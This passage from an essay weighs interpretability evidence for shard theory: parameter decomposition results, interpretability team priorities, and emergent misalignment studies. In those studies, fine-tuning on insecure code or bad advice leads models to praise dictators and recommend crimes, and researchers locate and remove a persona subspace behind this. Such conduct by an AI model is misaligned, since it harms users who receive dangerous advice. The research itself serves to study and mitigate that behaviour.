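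The real-pattern view is compatible with this result, but the view is less useful than its defenders might like. An engineer can use it to reject some explanations, but thousands remain, and they may imply different predictions about what will happen if someone damages or retrains the network. Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter to a person who wants only prediction and control. They also say that choosing the sparsest explanation does not leave only one.

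### Looking for joints in the weights

A sceptic argued in a forum post that things in the world leave traces all over a network, with no reason to collect in one place, so studying weights and activations is close to hopeless. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, agreed that the traces need not line up with particular weights, neurons or layers. He replied that researchers would in that case need a different representation of the weights, one that divides the learned algorithm into its natural parts. Such a representation could exist even if it matched none of the parts engineers use to describe the network.

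For example, suppose one unit holds the strength of juice plus the strength of milk, and another holds juice minus milk. Neither unit tracks juice alone, but half their sum is the strength of juice, and half their difference is the strength of milk. Someone who looked only at single units would miss the sharp division between juice and milk. The reply shows that such a division is possible, but experiments are needed to find out whether a large network has one.

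Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find it. The version that Lee Sharkey described on AXRP needed too much compute for large networks and was too sensitive to its settings. Goodfire, the company where Bushnaq and Sharkey work, reports that a later version passed a test on a toy network with five known directions. It used one of its 20 components for each direction and shrank the other 15 to almost nothing.

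The latest version, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), divides each of a network's weight matrices into subcomponents that each respond to one pattern of inputs and produce one pattern of outputs. On any input, as few subcomponents as possible should matter, and the rest should be removable in any combination without changing the output. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score, so both count as important. During training, the program searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most, then adjusts the subcomponents to reduce that change.

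This requirement discourages splitting, a problem in autoencoders. If the method produced ten narrow copies of one mechanism and marked only one as important for a given input, the output would have to stay the same whether the other nine were present or absent. But with several present, the mechanism's effect would be too large and the output would change.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. They made 38,912 subcomponents available, and the method used about 10,000 of them, with about 205 important at any one position in a text. When they repeated the process with half, twice and four times the capacity, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 by the criterion for this comparison. In the activation-based dictionaries they tested, the number of items in use grew almost as fast as the number available.

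This kind of levelling off counts against the regress argument because it suggests that something in the network limits how far division goes. It is the best evidence yet for a privileged division of a language model. The exact number is less certain, since two reasonable criteria for counting an item as in use give 7,000 and 10,000. A realist can fairly reply that both numbers are far below the number of items available.

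The reconstruction also has serious gaps. With every subcomponent switched on, the model predicted text almost as well as the original, but with only the important ones on, it did about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training. The division withstood a short search for harmful removals, but a long search found removals that made the output almost useless. Some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, so the method had not separated everything. Bushnaq and colleagues note that one must first accept that large networks have true mechanisms.

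The subcomponents are also very different from shards. One responds to words such as "and" and "or", another to newlines. The model learned by predicting text, and none of this research compares the subcomponents by the rewards that produced them. To find shards, researchers would have to apply the method to an agent trained by reinforcement learning and then group the subcomponents, which would again require choosing how similar the members of a group must be.

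Some leading teams have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey writes that his team at Anthropic used to aim for a full understanding of networks by dividing them into interpretable components. It has shifted towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because it needs to investigate real cases of misbehaviour and partly because reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. The team also now studies models at several levels of abstraction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar, earlier change by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Both teams expect to do useful work without finding such a division, but their decisions aren't evidence that networks lack joints, since a team can stop looking for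 a division that exists.

### One trait from several kinds of training

Realists have other evidence that doesn't depend on dividing up a whole network. If different training runs keep producing the same unit, researchers are less likely to have invented it. The clearest cases come from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They further trained a well-behaved language model on about 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

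Researchers can look for a direction that corresponds to such a trait by subtracting a model's average activations for good answers from its average activations for bad ones. They often call this direction a persona vector, because it seems to represent the sort of character the model is playing. Soligo and colleagues found similar directions in models trained separately on different bad advice, and could use them to suppress misbehaviour across models.

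Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether the same parts of the network were responsible. They trained three copies of one language model, each on a different kind of bad advice. They then ranked 368 attention heads, which are components that carry information between words in a text, by how far each pushed the model in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the effects of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model. The table gives the share of answers that an AI judge rated as coherent but misaligned.

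| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

They also moved the effects of the three shared heads from one copy to another. On average, this restored between 59 and 119 per cent of the influence that the receiving copy's own heads had on its preference for bad answers. So the heads are partly interchangeable, as well as being in the same place. The tests used only nine prompts, and the medical copy had written all the example answers, which could have made the copies look more alike.

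The recurring unit may exist before the training that revealed it. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied a larger model in the same family before it was trained on bad advice. The model read identical answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in its activations defined a small subspace for each of four topics. These subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, while random ones would overlap by less than 0.001. In models later trained separately on bad advice, the corresponding directions had a similarity of 0.90, against a comparison value of 0.11.

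Nadaf then removed the subspace from the activations throughout a new round of training on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Removing Nadaf's subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. Adding the subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

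### What would make a trait direction a shard

None of these researchers call their directions shards. In the forum discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one participant suggested connecting shard theory with personas, but did not say how. The directions influence decisions, which is part of the definition of a shard, but the other parts of the definition need more evidence.

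The first gap is that all these models learned their bad advice by copying examples, without any reward to reinforce it. The subspace that Nadaf found existed before this training, which strengthened it but did not create it. The original model had already been trained to predict text and then to follow instructions, and Nadaf leaves open which stage created the subspace. If it came from predicting text, it would not be a shard by Pope and Turner's definition, however often it recurred. Loosening the definition to include anything that training has strengthened would make it cover a great deal that has nothing to do with reward.

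Researchers would also need models with separate origins. The copies in these experiments began with the same weights, so they could have inherited the same heads and directions, which makes recurrence less surprising. A stronger test would use models that began from different random weights and learned from different data. Heads in such models have no matching positions, so researchers would have to compare what the units do. If the same trait still appeared as one unit in each model, it would start to look like a category that is useful to many researchers, not just those who study one family of models.

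Even then, recurrence wouldn't show where the unit ends. Nadaf chose to keep four dimensions for each topic, and Haseeb and Tahir chose to examine five heads. When they looked at the top ten heads instead, any two copies shared seven. A realist can say that every copy contains the unit's core and that its edges are blurred, like a cloud's.

Some of Nadaf's results concern updates, so they also bear on Drori's proposal. Nadaf compared the first update a model would make from insecure code with the first update from the same code in an educational setting. Both made misaligned answers more likely, and their effects across 75 groups of test questions were correlated at 0.99. The insecure version's effect was only about 7 per cent stronger. An update from harmless conversation pointed more closely towards misalignment than either. A dictionary trained on updates might therefore sort them by kind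 of text and fail to capture the small difference that matters for values.

Removing the subspace from the updates instead of the activations had no effect on misalignment (26.6 per cent of answers against 26.7). So a trait that forms a neat unit in a model's activations may not form one in its updates. These updates came from training on example answers, and training on rewards may produce tidier ones. Someone who tries Drori's method could check this by training several agents on the same rewards from different starting weights and comparing the effects of removing each item.

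Another difficulty is that the effects of training vary widely in breadth. A shard becomes active only in certain contexts, but training a model on bad medical advice can change its answers about almost anything. A trainer who expected a separate shard for medicine would have grouped too little together. Lindsey reports the opposite problem with Anthropic's efforts to shape the character of its model Claude, which often change behaviour only in narrow contexts. If a trainer rewards honesty in customer service, assuming there is a single honesty-shard, and the model becomes more honest only with customers, the trainer has grouped too much together. In both cases the trainer can find the mistake by testing the model in new situations, without first settling what counts as one shard.
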